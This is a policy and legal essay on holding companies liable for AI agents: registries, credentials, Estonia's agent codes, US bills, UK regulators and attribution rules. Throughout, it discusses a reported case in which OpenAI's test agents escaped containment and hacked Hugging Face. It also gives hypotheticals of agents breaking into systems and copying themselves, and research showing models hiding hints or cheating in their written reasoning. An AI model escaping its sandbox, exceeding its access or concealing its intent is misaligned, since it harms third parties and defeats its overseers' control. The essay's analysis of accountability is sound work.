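A website has no such conflict of interest. ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent's leash in the receiving system* describes an Estonian working group's argument that limits on an agent belong in the systems that receive its actions. For example, the haulier's software refuses an agent's request for a $900 van if its credential has a $300 limit, and this works even if the agent is faulty or hostile. But each website has data only on its own visitors, so an agent that tries one stolen password at each of 500 sites may look harmless to all of them.

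A website also has to tell agents from people, which is hard if an agent operates a customer's own browser. In a suit partly about this problem, Amazon alleges that Perplexity's shopping agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argues that an agent working for a customer has the customer's permission to be there. Amazon's injunction is on hold during the appeal, and the courts have not finally settled whether such an agent must identify itself as an agent.

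The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require AI-powered web crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose to the sites they visit, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots*. Crawlers collect pages in bulk, so the bill may not cover an agent that shops in one customer's browser. Websites could instead ask every visitor to prove they are human, but that would burden human visitors too.

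### Registration under the AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI said the Hugging Face intruders were its agents. The bill mainly aims to increase competition. It would let customers of a large online platform choose an outside agent to shop or manage their accounts there, and the platform would have to admit the agent on fair terms. In return, the agent's provider would join a registry run by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, calls it a registry for trusted AI agents.

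The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft released on 29 June, sets out the procedure for platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. If a shopper on one of them wants a start-up's agent to buy her a kettle, the start-up must register before its agent uses the platform's interface, but the FTC may let it register by vouching for itself. The FTC or a recognised certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not make the start-up wait for the result, so for up to six months the entry could rest on little more than the start-up's own word.

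The draft bars certifiers that get most of their revenue from a single provider or platform. This would prevent one big client from controlling a certifier, but a certifier with hundreds of small clients could still approve all of them for the fees.

The agent must protect the shopper's data, put her interests before its own, follow her reasonable expectations and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It can pass its authority to another company's agent only with her express permission, and the second agent then has the same duties. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and a "pattern or practice" of violations by them counts as a violation by the provider. The FTC can remove a provider from the register, and when it fines one, it must count each affected user as a separate violation.

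The agent must also keep real-time records, show them to the user on request, and delete them if the user tells it to. Deletion protects the user's privacy, but it would also let a dishonest user erase the evidence of what she told the agent to do.

A platform may block an agent in any of these circumstances:

- its provider has not registered
- it repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity
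- the customer has withdrawn consent
- it fails the platform's own privacy and security standards

A platform can use the last of these grounds only if it has filed its standards with the FTC. It must report the refusal, give the provider its reasons and allow time (provisionally 14 days) to fix the problem, during which it can keep the agent out. The provider can appeal, and the FTC may admit the agent if the refusal was arbitrary or the facts did not support it. The second ground requires repeated misconduct, so a platform that catches an agent in its first fraud would probably have to rely on its security standards.

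The draft lets a platform refuse unregistered agents but does not require it to. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), which analysed the bill as introduced, also points out that it does not address agents that control a user's browser and act on a platform as if they were the user. Registered agents would use a separate interface, but an unregistered agent could still try the one meant for humans, as Amazon says Perplexity's did.

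The bill also does little for anyone an agent harms. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent does something nobody authorised. The June draft leaves part of that problem to a working group of federal agencies, which would develop proposals on harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake". The draft gives victims no right to sue, and it would not have covered OpenAI's agents in July because no platform user had authorised them.

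Ellen Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, doubts in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the technology is ready. She argues that nobody can yet produce a reliable record of why an agent acted as it did, and that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them. She does not think this defeats the proposal, because a legal requirement can push the technology forward if institutions are capable of enforcing it. Her doubt about the FTC is harder to answer, because the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire members of independent commissions in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), and a president would have much to gain from controlling an agency that decides which agents may enter the largest platforms.

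### The Stop Rogue AI Act and work at NIST

In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. Axios first reported the bill in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). It would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards within a year for controlling agents on an organisation's network. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, the standards would cover how to keep a continuous inventory of agents, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them and cut off their access. The verification should rest on more than "a vendor's word".

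Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The standards would be guidance for everyone else. The sponsors' summary mentions neither a public register nor fines. Federal purchasing could still spread the standards, since a software company that adds identity checks for government customers may well sell the same product to others. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell network security or internet domain services and could expect some of that business.

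This approach has one advantage over Warner's in a case like the July break-in, because a company with a live inventory can treat any agent missing from it as an intruder, whether or not the agent presents a credential. Hugging Face might have noticed the attack sooner, though the inventory would not have shown whose agents they were.

NIST has already begun an AI Agent Standards Initiative, though its stated reasons concern adoption more than liability. The National Law Review quotes its warning that, without confidence in agents and common ways for them to work together, innovators may face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". PYMNTS reported that NIST planned listening sessions in April 2026, before any concrete guidance, and quoted a critic who complained of "more RFIs [requests for information], more listening sessions, more convening". NIST's pace matters because both bills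 depend on it. Warner's draft would give NIST 180 days to find or write standards for revocable credentials, checks of an agent's identity and registration, and records of what agents do.

### Estonia's agent codes

Most Estonians have a state-issued digital identity that they use to sign documents and log in to public services. In June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan to extend this system to AI agents, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). A person or company could let an agent view but not change data, prepare a payment, or spend up to a limit. Michal said it must be clear who is acting for whom and "who is ultimately responsible".

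Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, writes in *Built for Delegation* (2026) that the plan gives agents no rights or legal personhood, contrary to some headlines. He explains that it builds on the ways Estonians already delegate authority to one another.

The bill that followed is narrower than the June plan. It would let a person register an "agent code" in a shared register, where the authorities could look up whom an agent acts for. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reported that the first draft had allowed companies to register and people to have several agents, but that the government had cut this to one agent per individual at first. Under that limit, the caterer could not register, and a private customer could register a purchasing agent but not the delivery agent it appoints.

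Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of criticism, calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and possibly dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that an agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, about as secure as a national ID card. If the code is only a number in a register, a fraudster who learns the number can quote it. According to ComplexDiscovery, the data protection regulator has also questioned what an entry in the register could prove. No ministry had approved the draft by the October deadline.

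The cabinet approved the bill anyway on 12 November, according to Äripäev's *Valitsus kiitis heaks kriitikat pälvinud AI-agentide agendikoodi loomise* (2026), and it now goes to parliament. It would amend the Public Information Act, according to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026). A separate state project may supply some of what Cybernetica found missing. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes work on rules and technical foundations for verifying an agent's authority, defining responsibilities and tracing actions in public services. For now, use of Estonia's register would be voluntary, so it would create no duty to sign.

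### Duties to name somebody without a credential

Governments have also tried to make someone responsible for AI without requiring agents to carry credentials. In July 2022 the British government proposed that legal liability for AI should always rest with an identified or identifiable legal person, whether a company or a human being. It did not propose a register or a checkpoint. In its March 2023 white paper, the government replaced this idea with a looser principle of "accountability and governance", which existing regulators would apply without a new statute. It concluded that it was too early to legislate on liability.

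The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would require foreign developers to designate a US agent, meaning a person or firm that receives legal papers on their behalf. An American claimant could then sue without serving papers abroad. The agent is not normally liable for what the developer owes, so a judgment against a developer with no American assets may still be hard to collect.

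China has gone further with general rules on identity. Companies must file details of certain algorithms that can influence public opinion, and many online services must verify their users' real identities. Since September 2025, AI companies have also had to include a label identifying the provider in the metadata of AI-generated files. These rules can connect a service to a company or an account to a person, but they do not by themselves show whether the person or an agent was using the account at a given time.

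### Escaped agents, stolen keys and front men

Rules about what a website asks its visitors can't stop an agent that bypasses the login, as OpenAI's agents did. Legislators could also require a checkpoint on outgoing traffic, where the deployer's network or cloud provider would block any agent that lacks a credential and keep logs that investigators could match against a victim's. The state could then punish a deployer for letting an unsigned agent reach the internet, without proving that anyone intended or foresaw the break-in. Checkpoints elsewhere would also hinder an agent that stays loose, since it may need to rent servers, open accounts or spend money. But the July agents had already got past one barrier between them and the internet, and a checkpoint on outgoing traffic might have failed too.

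If someone steals a signing key, every checkpoint accepts the thief's agent and the records lead to an innocent company. The loss could be divided as it is in payment law. In the US, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for a thief's purchases, and nothing for those made after reporting the card missing. A law on agents could similarly presume that the signer is responsible, let it rebut the presumption by proving theft, and free it from liability for anything that happens after it reports the theft. The limit should probably be higher for a company than for a consumer, to give the company a reason to keep its keys in secure hardware. Someone else, such as an insurer or a fund that all signers pay into, would still have to cover the rest of the victim's loss.

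Suppose a fraud ring pays a student $200 to accept responsibility for 300 agents. The signature is genuine, but the student has no savings and may not know what the agents do. Better identity checks would not help much. Britain has required new company directors to verify their identity since November 2025, but a willing front man can pass such a check with his own passport.

The law has to make the student's signature insufficient. It could hold whoever actually controls an agent liable alongside the signer, and make it an offence to hide behind a front man. It could also require a deposit or insurance that rises with the number and powers of the agents, so that someone with no money could not sign for 300 of them. An insurer would then want to know who the student was working for. Estonia's limit of one agent per person would also block this fraud, but it would stop a small business from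 running a dozen legitimate agents.

Agents that run on a home computer, using a model whose weights anyone can download, need neither a cloud provider nor a model provider. Warner's draft is meant to cover them by treating a user who runs a shopping agent for herself as a provider, with the same duty to register. That seems burdensome for a hobbyist. It would be more proportionate to let people run what they like at home and require a credential when the agent moves money or changes an account on someone else's system, because the bank or website can still check it. Neither rule would stop an agent run at home from hacking. Investigators would then have to trace an internet connection, as they do with a human hacker.

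Anonymity is an objection to registers because many people have good reasons to keep their names out of them. A woman hiding from a violent husband might use an agent to look for a flat, and an employee might use one to send documents to a journalist. South Korea's experience with identity checks is a warning. From 2007 it required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular online services, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the requirement down, having seen little sign that it had reduced illegal posts.

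Supporters of credentials can reply that a website doesn't need to learn the name. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only under a court order, as Chan and colleagues suggest. This protects the woman from the landlord, but hackers could steal the stored names or a hostile government could demand them. The duty would do less harm if it covered payments, account changes and running code on other people's machines, but exempted reading, searching and publishing.

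### Whether agents can be counted

All these schemes assume that there is a definite agent for the credential to describe, an assumption that *How to Count AIs* challenges. An agent has no body, and it can copy itself, split a task among the copies, merge their results and delete them. Suppose the caterer's purchasing agent makes 50 copies of itself, one of them breaks into a rival's accounts, and all 50 then combine their notes and shut down. If a court orders the guilty agent off the network, it is unclear what the caterer has to switch off. A new copy with the same notes and a fresh credential might commit another break-in.

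The article distinguishes the problem of tying each act to a human principal from that of sorting many AIs into lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law could give the AIs themselves reasons to behave. It proposes to solve both with a new kind of registered company, the algorithmic corporation, which humans would own and AIs would run. The company could hold money, make contracts and be sued. A victim would sue the company, whichever AI copy had done the harm, and the register would identify the company's owners. The AIs running the company would have a reason to keep out copies with other aims, because those copies could cost the company its money.

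The proposal is attractive in practice because courts have long handled lawsuits against companies whose staff come and go, and do not need to decide whether a bank is the same bank after half its employees leave.

One objection is that most victims do not need the agents counted. Once OpenAI had come forward, it was clear which company to sue without numbering the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If the law makes the deployer answer for every copy, the caterer is responsible for all 50, and a judge can order the caterer to stop the conduct rather than to switch off a particular copy.

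A separate company could even leave victims worse off, because shareholders normally lose only what they put in. If the caterer sets up an algorithmic corporation with $50,000 and the corporation's agents do $2 million of damage, the victims may collect 2.5 cents on the dollar, while the caterer keeps its vans and premises. Shipping law offers an extreme example. After the *Titanic* sank, its owner asked a US court to limit its liability to about $92,000, roughly the value of the recovered lifeboats and the fares, against claims of about $16 million. It settled for $664,000.

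Requiring each company to hold assets or insurance would narrow the gap, but someone has to set the amount before anyone knows what the agents will do. A flat $1 million would be too much for an agent that buys chairs and far too little for one that can break into a hospital's computers. A legislature could make the owners liable for whatever the company cannot pay, but that would remove much of what makes a company attractive to own.

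The incentive argument is also speculative. It works only if the AIs care about the company's money, or if their developers can train them to act as though they do. An agent that escapes may abandon the company and its assets. The proposal would be most useful for agents that go on trading after the person who launched them has died, sold the business or lost control of it, because the deployer may then have no money or no longer exist. While the deployer is solvent, making it liable for what every copy does gives the victim more to collect and requires no new kind of company.

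## Treating the agent's act as the act of the company that runs it

Once a victim knows whose agent did the damage, the law still has to connect the agent's act to the company, a step lawyers call attribution. A company can't sign a lease or crash a van itself, so the law treats certain acts of the people who work for it as the company's own. A statute or a court could treat an AI agent's acts as the deployer's in the same way.

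The weakest attribution rule only stops a company from arguing that it is not liable because the AI acted alone. A stronger rule treats the agent like an employee, so the company answers for wrongs the agent commits in the course of its work. The strongest rule, full no-fault attribution, treats the agent's acts as the company's own, regardless of how careful the company was or what task it set.

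| Rule | What the claimant must still show | Would OpenAI owe Hugging Face for the July break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| No excuse that the AI acted alone | Usually, that the company was careless | Only if its containment or monitoring was careless |
| Agent treated as an employee | That the act would be a wrong if an employee did it, and was part of the job | Probably, since the agents were working on the task it had set |
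| Full no-fault attribution | That the company's agent did it | Yes |

### Barring the excuse that the AI acted alone

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, is the clearest example of the weakest rule. It adds a section to the state's Civil Code under which a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The bill defines AI broadly enough to include spam filters as well as agents.

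Suppose the florist whose van the delivery agent cancelled sues the caterer in California. Because the caterer used AI, it cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent decided on its own to break into the haulier's booking system. But the florist must still prove that the caterer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure cost her the day's trade. The statute leaves the caterer every other defence, so it can present evidence about causation and foreseeability and try to show that someone else, such as the freight broker, was more at fault. The Senate added amendments on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

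Foreseeability is likely to cause the most trouble. The caterer is not allowed to argue that the agent acted alone, but it can argue that nobody could have expected a delivery agent to start hacking. On the same facts, these arguments are nearly the same, and a court will have to draw a line between them. One workable approach would be to let the caterer argue about what it knew and could have done, such as how it tested the agent and what warnings the broker gave, and to disregard any argument about who made the decision. The nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September relies on this section, so a San Francisco court may be among the first to draw such a line.

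The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. It removes an argument that might have confused a jury but creates no new ground for suing anyone. It applies only to civil claims, so prosecutors cannot use it.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 declaring that an AI is not a legal person. These laws prevent anyone from arguing that the AI itself owes damages, but they do not settle who does. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and also make their owners or users responsible for harm the systems cause.

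### Regulators in Britain and New Zealand

British regulators have reached a similar position without a new statute. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also enforces consumer law, and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications. On 30 October 2026 the four published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on personal AI agents, the kind that shop or manage accounts for a consumer. It describes how existing law applies to these agents, what each regulator is working on and how the four will cooperate. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what the regulators expect of firms that sell such products.

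A statement by regulators cannot change the law, so its force depends on the rules each regulator already enforces. The most explicit of these rules on attribution are in the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published in March. It says a business answers for its AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied the agent. In one example, an agent handling refunds overlooks the shop's own extended returns period. The shop should check the agent's decisions regularly and correct mistakes quickly, or it may break consumer law. The maximum fine is 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be £2 million for a shop that sells £20 million of goods a year. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) repeated that consumer rules apply to agents as to any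 other product.

New Zealand's Commerce Commission took the same position in November. A firm is responsible when its chatbot promises refunds the firm does not offer, even if the firm bought the chatbot from someone else, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026). The guidance explains two existing statutes and adds no new law.

Most of this protects people who deal with the business. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in July, so a consumer regulator would have had little role in dealing with an intrusion into its servers. Data protection law can go further because it covers anyone whose details a company holds, customer or not. Britain's data protection regulator has made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about agents that reached outside systems during tests. In *AI agents*, Neely (2026) quotes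 a director at the regulator, who said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely also notes that the regulator has found nobody in breach and has asked for evidence to help it write a statutory code. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, a DRCF paper had already found in March that one agent can trigger duties under several regimes at once and expose gaps between them.

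### What courts have decided

Courts held companies responsible for their computers' mistakes long before language models existed. In 1972 a US appeals court ruled that State Farm had to honor a lapsed car insurance policy that its computer had mistakenly reinstated after the driver had killed a pedestrian. The court reasoned that the computer had only done what State Farm's people had programmed it to do. That reasoning is harder to apply to an agent that works out its own steps.

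The best-known recent case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It wrongly told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website explained that the reduction was not available after travel, and the airline refused to pay. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took the airline's defence to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

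The tribunal attributed the chatbot's words to Air Canada, but it also found that the airline had been careless in not making sure the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt therefore won on negligence, and Air Canada could not avoid liability by arguing that the chatbot acted on its own. A claimant in California today might win in much the same way. The tribunal seems to have needed little evidence of carelessness beyond the wrong answer itself. Its decisions do not bind other courts.

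The German ruling of June 2026 against Google, over its AI search summaries, also concerned words the company had chosen to show the public. A court could follow both decisions and still find OpenAI not responsible, since neither involved an agent that broke into a stranger's computers.

### Treating the agent as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has worked out the fullest version of the employee rule. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) starts from the premise that liability requires a harmful act, and in law only people act. The law lets companies act through their employees. In his view, it does so because a company controls its employees, benefits from their work, and is in the best position to correct them when they misbehave. He argues that the same is true of a company's algorithms. If the law accepted that an algorithm's conduct can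 be the company's conduct, existing corporate liability rules would apply without further legislation for each kind of harm.

*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) proposes that courts treat an algorithm like a human employee if the company exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for civil and criminal harm the algorithm causes. Without such a rule, a company that replaces a clerk with software may also shed its liability for what the clerk used to do. This incentive to automate could matter soon, since almost 40 per cent of companies in a 2025 survey aimed to replace part of their workforce with AI, as Tara Brady notes in a post for a New York University law journal.

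OpenAI would probably meet the test for the July agents. It trained the models, set the task, supplied the computers and wanted the results. The law requires only that an employer had the power to direct the work, not that it controlled a driver's hands on the wheel. The same reasoning answers an argument OpenAI's lawyers could make, that it had no control over agents that had escaped. If losing control were a defence, companies would avoid liability in the cases where an attribution rule is most needed.

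The caterer is a less certain case. It benefits from its purchasing agent and sets the spending limit, but it did not train the model and could not change its behavior. The company that sells the agent has more control and makes money from it. A court might find that the agent had two employers, and would then have to divide the damages between them.

Employers are also liable only for acts connected with the job, which excludes the bouncer's leaving his post to attack a rival. This limit might not protect OpenAI, because US courts interpret "connected with the job" broadly. In a 1972 antitrust case against Hilton Hotels, an employee who bought supplies for a Portland hotel had threatened to drop a supplier that would not contribute to a local association, against Hilton's instructions. An appeals court upheld the company's conviction because he had been acting within his job. An AI agent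 that breaks into a server to pass its company's test seems to be acting within its job in much the same way.

The company would still be liable only if the agent's act would have been wrongful when done by a human. Suppose the haulier's calendar shows the wrong day, and the caterer's delivery agent books a van that the florist had already reserved. A careful human clerk might have made the same booking, so the caterer would owe nothing. If the agent had ignored a clear notice that the van was taken, the caterer would be liable for the agent's carelessness, even if the caterer had done everything right. The comparison is harder when an agent does something no clerk could do, such as making 4,000 bookings in a minute.

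An AI agent is not automatically an agent in the legal sense, which normally means a person with authority to act for somebody else. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* treats whether an AI tool can be one as an open question in English law, because AI tools have no legal personality. A statute could make the deployer liable as an employer would be, so that courts would not have to decide the question.

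### Slabe's objections

Darryl Slabe, a former Australian policy adviser who now studies AI liability in Cambridge, calls the employee rule "an elegant repair" but would not use it for criminal law. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) instead proposes a failure-to-prevent offence, under which a company could avoid conviction by proving it had taken reasonable precautions.

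He objects that the employee rule ignores how well the company was run. If the agent's act is the company's act, a laboratory that spent heavily on containment is as guilty as one that spent nothing. He is right about the verdict, but US prosecutors and judges do consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it and how much to fine it. In a civil claim, ignoring how well the company was run may be an advantage. Hugging Face could recover its costs without having to investigate how OpenAI designed its test environment, and OpenAI would have a reason to improve that environment because it would pay for every escape.

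Slabe also points out that most offences require a state of mind, which an agent doesn't have. Diamantis would infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe doubts that prosecutors could easily prove a pattern, and cites METR's account of how complex and expensive such an investigation would be. A pattern would be easier to show for the July attack, in which hundreds of agents took part and messaged one another, than for the agent that took somebody's place in a fitness class once.

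His remaining argument is about how the offence is drafted. Under the employee rule, a prosecutor must show that the agent's act meets every requirement of an existing crime, including those on authorisation and intent. Under an offence defined by harm, the prosecutor must prove only the harm and its connection with the company's system. That would make some prosecutions simpler, but Slabe's offence applies only above a certain level of harm. An agent that looked around a hospital's network and changed nothing might fall below that level, whereas a human who did the same could be guilty of unauthorised access. The employee rule handles that case better, if somebody can solve the problem of intent.

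Under US federal law, a company can be convicted for what any employee does within the job. English law, on Slabe's account, requires a senior manager acting within the scope of their authority. An English court that accepted an AI agent as an employee therefore still could not convict the company unless it also accepted the agent as a senior manager.

Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, sets out criteria for any rule that makes companies liable for algorithms. Among other things, the rule should produce good outcomes, have a realistic chance of being adopted and encourage software whose decisions people can explain. He finds that most of the available models fail these criteria, though he expects a better one to emerge.

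### No-fault liability for whoever deploys the model

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post published on the forum LessWrong soon after the July break-in, proposes making anyone who deploys a model liable for its actions "as if the company itself took those actions". The rule would cover both criminal and civil law. Where liability depends on intent, a court would ask whether the AI had that intent, even if nobody at the company did.

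The author gives several examples of who would answer, and adds the last two in replies to readers.

| Situation | Who answers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test | OpenAI, as if it had done the hacking |
| Anthropic runs its model Claude on Google's hardware | Anthropic |
| Google runs Kimi, a Chinese model, on its own hardware | Google |
| A private individual runs DeepSeek at home or on a rented cloud server | The individual |
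| A customer gives Claude an innocent task and Claude commits a crime while doing it | Anthropic |
| A customer asks Claude to commit a crime and it does so | The customer and Anthropic, unless Claude could not have realised that it was a crime |

Under these examples, a cloud provider is not liable for renting out its machines, and a company cannot avoid liability by using a free model from abroad. The examples are less clear about customers. One reader replied that when he opens Claude and starts a conversation, he is the one running the model, not Anthropic. If the caterer hires an agent from a software firm that uses Anthropic's model, the caterer, the firm and Anthropic could each be considered the deployer, and lawmakers would have to choose among them. Another reader would divide liability between the deployer and the developer.

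Despite its name, the proposal is milder than ordinary strict liability because it still requires fault, though by the AI rather than the company. One reader worried about thousands of lawsuits every day from people like a customer whose home-made deck collapses after bad advice from ChatGPT. The author replied that a private individual who gave the same advice would not be liable, so the company shouldn't be either. The proposal differs from Diamantis's employee rule mainly because it also covers individuals and has no exception for acts outside the job.

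The argument for holding the company liable regardless of fault is that the party best able to prevent harm will do so if it pays every time, and will otherwise spend its money on procedures that make it look blameless. A reader added another good reason to prefer no-fault liability to negligence while the field has no settled standard of care. If a company tests its model and finds a danger, the results can later help prove it was negligent to deploy it, which gives the company a reason to avoid testing. No-fault liability removes that reason, because the company is liable whether or not it knew of the danger.

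### The dog-bite objection

Most of the replies concerned the criminal half of the proposal. One reader accepted treating AI like a farm animal, whose owner pays damages for a trampled crop even if he did nothing wrong, but is not convicted of trespass. The reader added that if a man's dog bites someone, he should pay the medical bill, but it would be "frankly deranged" to treat him as if he had bitten the victim on purpose.

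The author answered that an AI is more like an employee than a dog, and that a convicted company normally pays a fine, with only the most irresponsible companies having to close. But a fined company would still have been convicted of a crime, and Slabe notes that the US Supreme Court has mostly confined criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties. The employee comparison is stronger than this objection allows, because the Hilton case shows that US law already convicts companies for acts they had forbidden, although convicting a company when no human had a guilty mind would be new.

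The comparison works badly for individuals, because a student who runs DeepSeek on a laptop can go to prison and a company cannot. The author suggested leniency for individuals, and a reader replied that anyone well advised would set up a shell company first. If individuals need protection from the criminal rule and companies face only fines, the criminal half of the proposal is justified only if fining a company is different enough from making it pay damages.

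### Whether any case needs the criminal rule

Another critic argued that treating an agent as an employee would seldom lead to a prosecution. State law does not usually hold a company criminally liable for a single crime by a junior employee. Federal law can, but the Justice Department's guidelines advise against charging a company for one rogue employee's isolated act if the company has a strong compliance programme. The critic thought OpenAI would very probably not have faced charges if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face.

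Someone else replied that the employee would have been prosecuted. The employee could stand trial, and would presumably lose the job and with it access to OpenAI's computers. When an AI agent does the hacking, there is no employee to prosecute, so a rule that spares the company leaves no one to hold responsible. This is the best answer in the discussion because it shows that the ordinary practice of sparing companies depends on having an employee to punish. A prosecutor might also hesitate to call an attack by 700 agents an isolated act.

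The same critic repeatedly asked for a case that all existing remedies together would not deter enough but a new criminal rule would. The author offered a model that steals research from a competitor, one that gives concrete advice on a terrorist attack, and one that takes control of a car and drives it into somebody. The critic replied that a company would not face charges for most of these acts if an employee committed them, and that a civil suit was the larger threat. Another reader imagined a model from Meta that spreads copies of itself and hacks the enemies of whoever runs it, but only when it expects that person to escape liability. The critic thought anyone who knowingly ran such a model would be negligent, perhaps criminally so.

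The claim that no case needs the rule is stronger against its criminal half than its civil half, because no-fault damages would fill the gap in civil law that Weil describes. A criminal rule is most useful when the victim does not want to sue. Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI, but a prosecutor would not have needed its consent. Slabe argues that a conviction also condemns the conduct publicly and can lead to court supervision, which a payment between two companies does not do. But California has sued without Hugging Face and is asking a civil court to change OpenAI's practices. If California wins, the case will support the critic's claim by showing that existing law can do most of what the criminal rule was supposed to do.

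One reader would rather punish the model, with a court banning everyone from running a convicted model and others closely related to it until its developer had shown that it was safer. The ban would stop the conduct, as dismissing an employee does, and would apply to downloaded models. It would also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. If a stranger's unusual prompt made a model commit a crime, a hospital that had built its appointment system on the same model would have to switch the system off. Courts would also struggle to decide which models were closely related, since a developer could release many slightly different versions and claim that only one had committed the crime.

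### Evidence of an AI's intent

Both the employee rule and the no-fault proposal need some way to establish what an agent knew or was trying to do. One reader thought this impossible. He argued that an AI has no mental states and few juries would accept that it does, so a rule that depends on them would never make anybody liable. He added that when the law attributes knowledge to a company or a ship, it always does so through a human being who had that knowledge.

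A 2020 case in Singapore's highest court partly supports him. Two computer programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange wanted to cancel the trades, which it could do if the other side had known about the mistake. The court looked at what the programmer had known, because the program could only follow its instructions. The programmer's knowledge is much less informative when an agent chooses its own methods, as nobody at OpenAI knew, for example, which passwords the agents would try.

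A legislature could avoid the question of whether an AI has a mind by defining what counts as intent. It might treat an agent as knowing that it lacked permission if the agent had received clear information saying so and then acted to get around the restriction. The LessWrong author has something like this in mind, and wants to excuse an agent that helps a customer buy a gun if nothing suggested that the customer was a terrorist.

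The most obvious evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Suppose the delivery agent wrote that the haulier's system would not let it cancel the florist's booking, so it would try the dispatcher's password. A jury could find that the agent knew it had no permission without deciding whether the agent was conscious. If a customer claiming to be the dispatcher had given it the password, the same login would look innocent.

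But a model's written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints to the answers to test questions. When the model used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The same year, OpenAI researchers found that a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it. A company that could be prosecuted on the basis of its agents' reasoning would have a reason to train them this way, or to stop keeping records of the reasoning. The intent rule could therefore make companies reluctant to collect evidence, which is the problem no-fault liability was meant to remove.

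An agent's actions are harder to disguise. An investigator can look for repeated attempts after a refusal, the use of someone else's credentials, false statements to the system's owner and deleted logs. Messages between agents may also help, as they did in July. An investigator can also run the same model through the same situation hundreds of times with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human suspect. If the delivery agent cancels the booking when the haulier's system refuses permission, but stops when another van is available, the test suggests that it entered the system deliberately to free a van. The author would also accept measurements of a model's internal activity, which experts would need to interpret.

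All of this depends on records and models that the company holds. If a party destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, a US federal court can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. A statute could extend that presumption to companies that never kept adequate logs, so that a missing record of an agent's reasoning would count against the deployer.

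## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

A rule that treats an agent's act as the company's own is easiest to apply when one company trained the model, built the agent and ran it, as OpenAI did in July. But most businesses buy their agents, so what an agent does usually depends on several companies.

Suppose the caterer buys its purchasing agent from a software firm, which built it on a model trained by an AI laboratory. The caterer gives the agent an administrator's password to all its computers and turns off the setting that requires human approval for unusual steps. It then tells the agent to book a popular venue for a client's June wedding, but the date is taken. The agent installs a password-guessing program, gets into the venue's booking system and deletes three months of bookings while trying to free the date. The venue, which has never dealt with the caterer,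 spends $100,000 repairing the damage.

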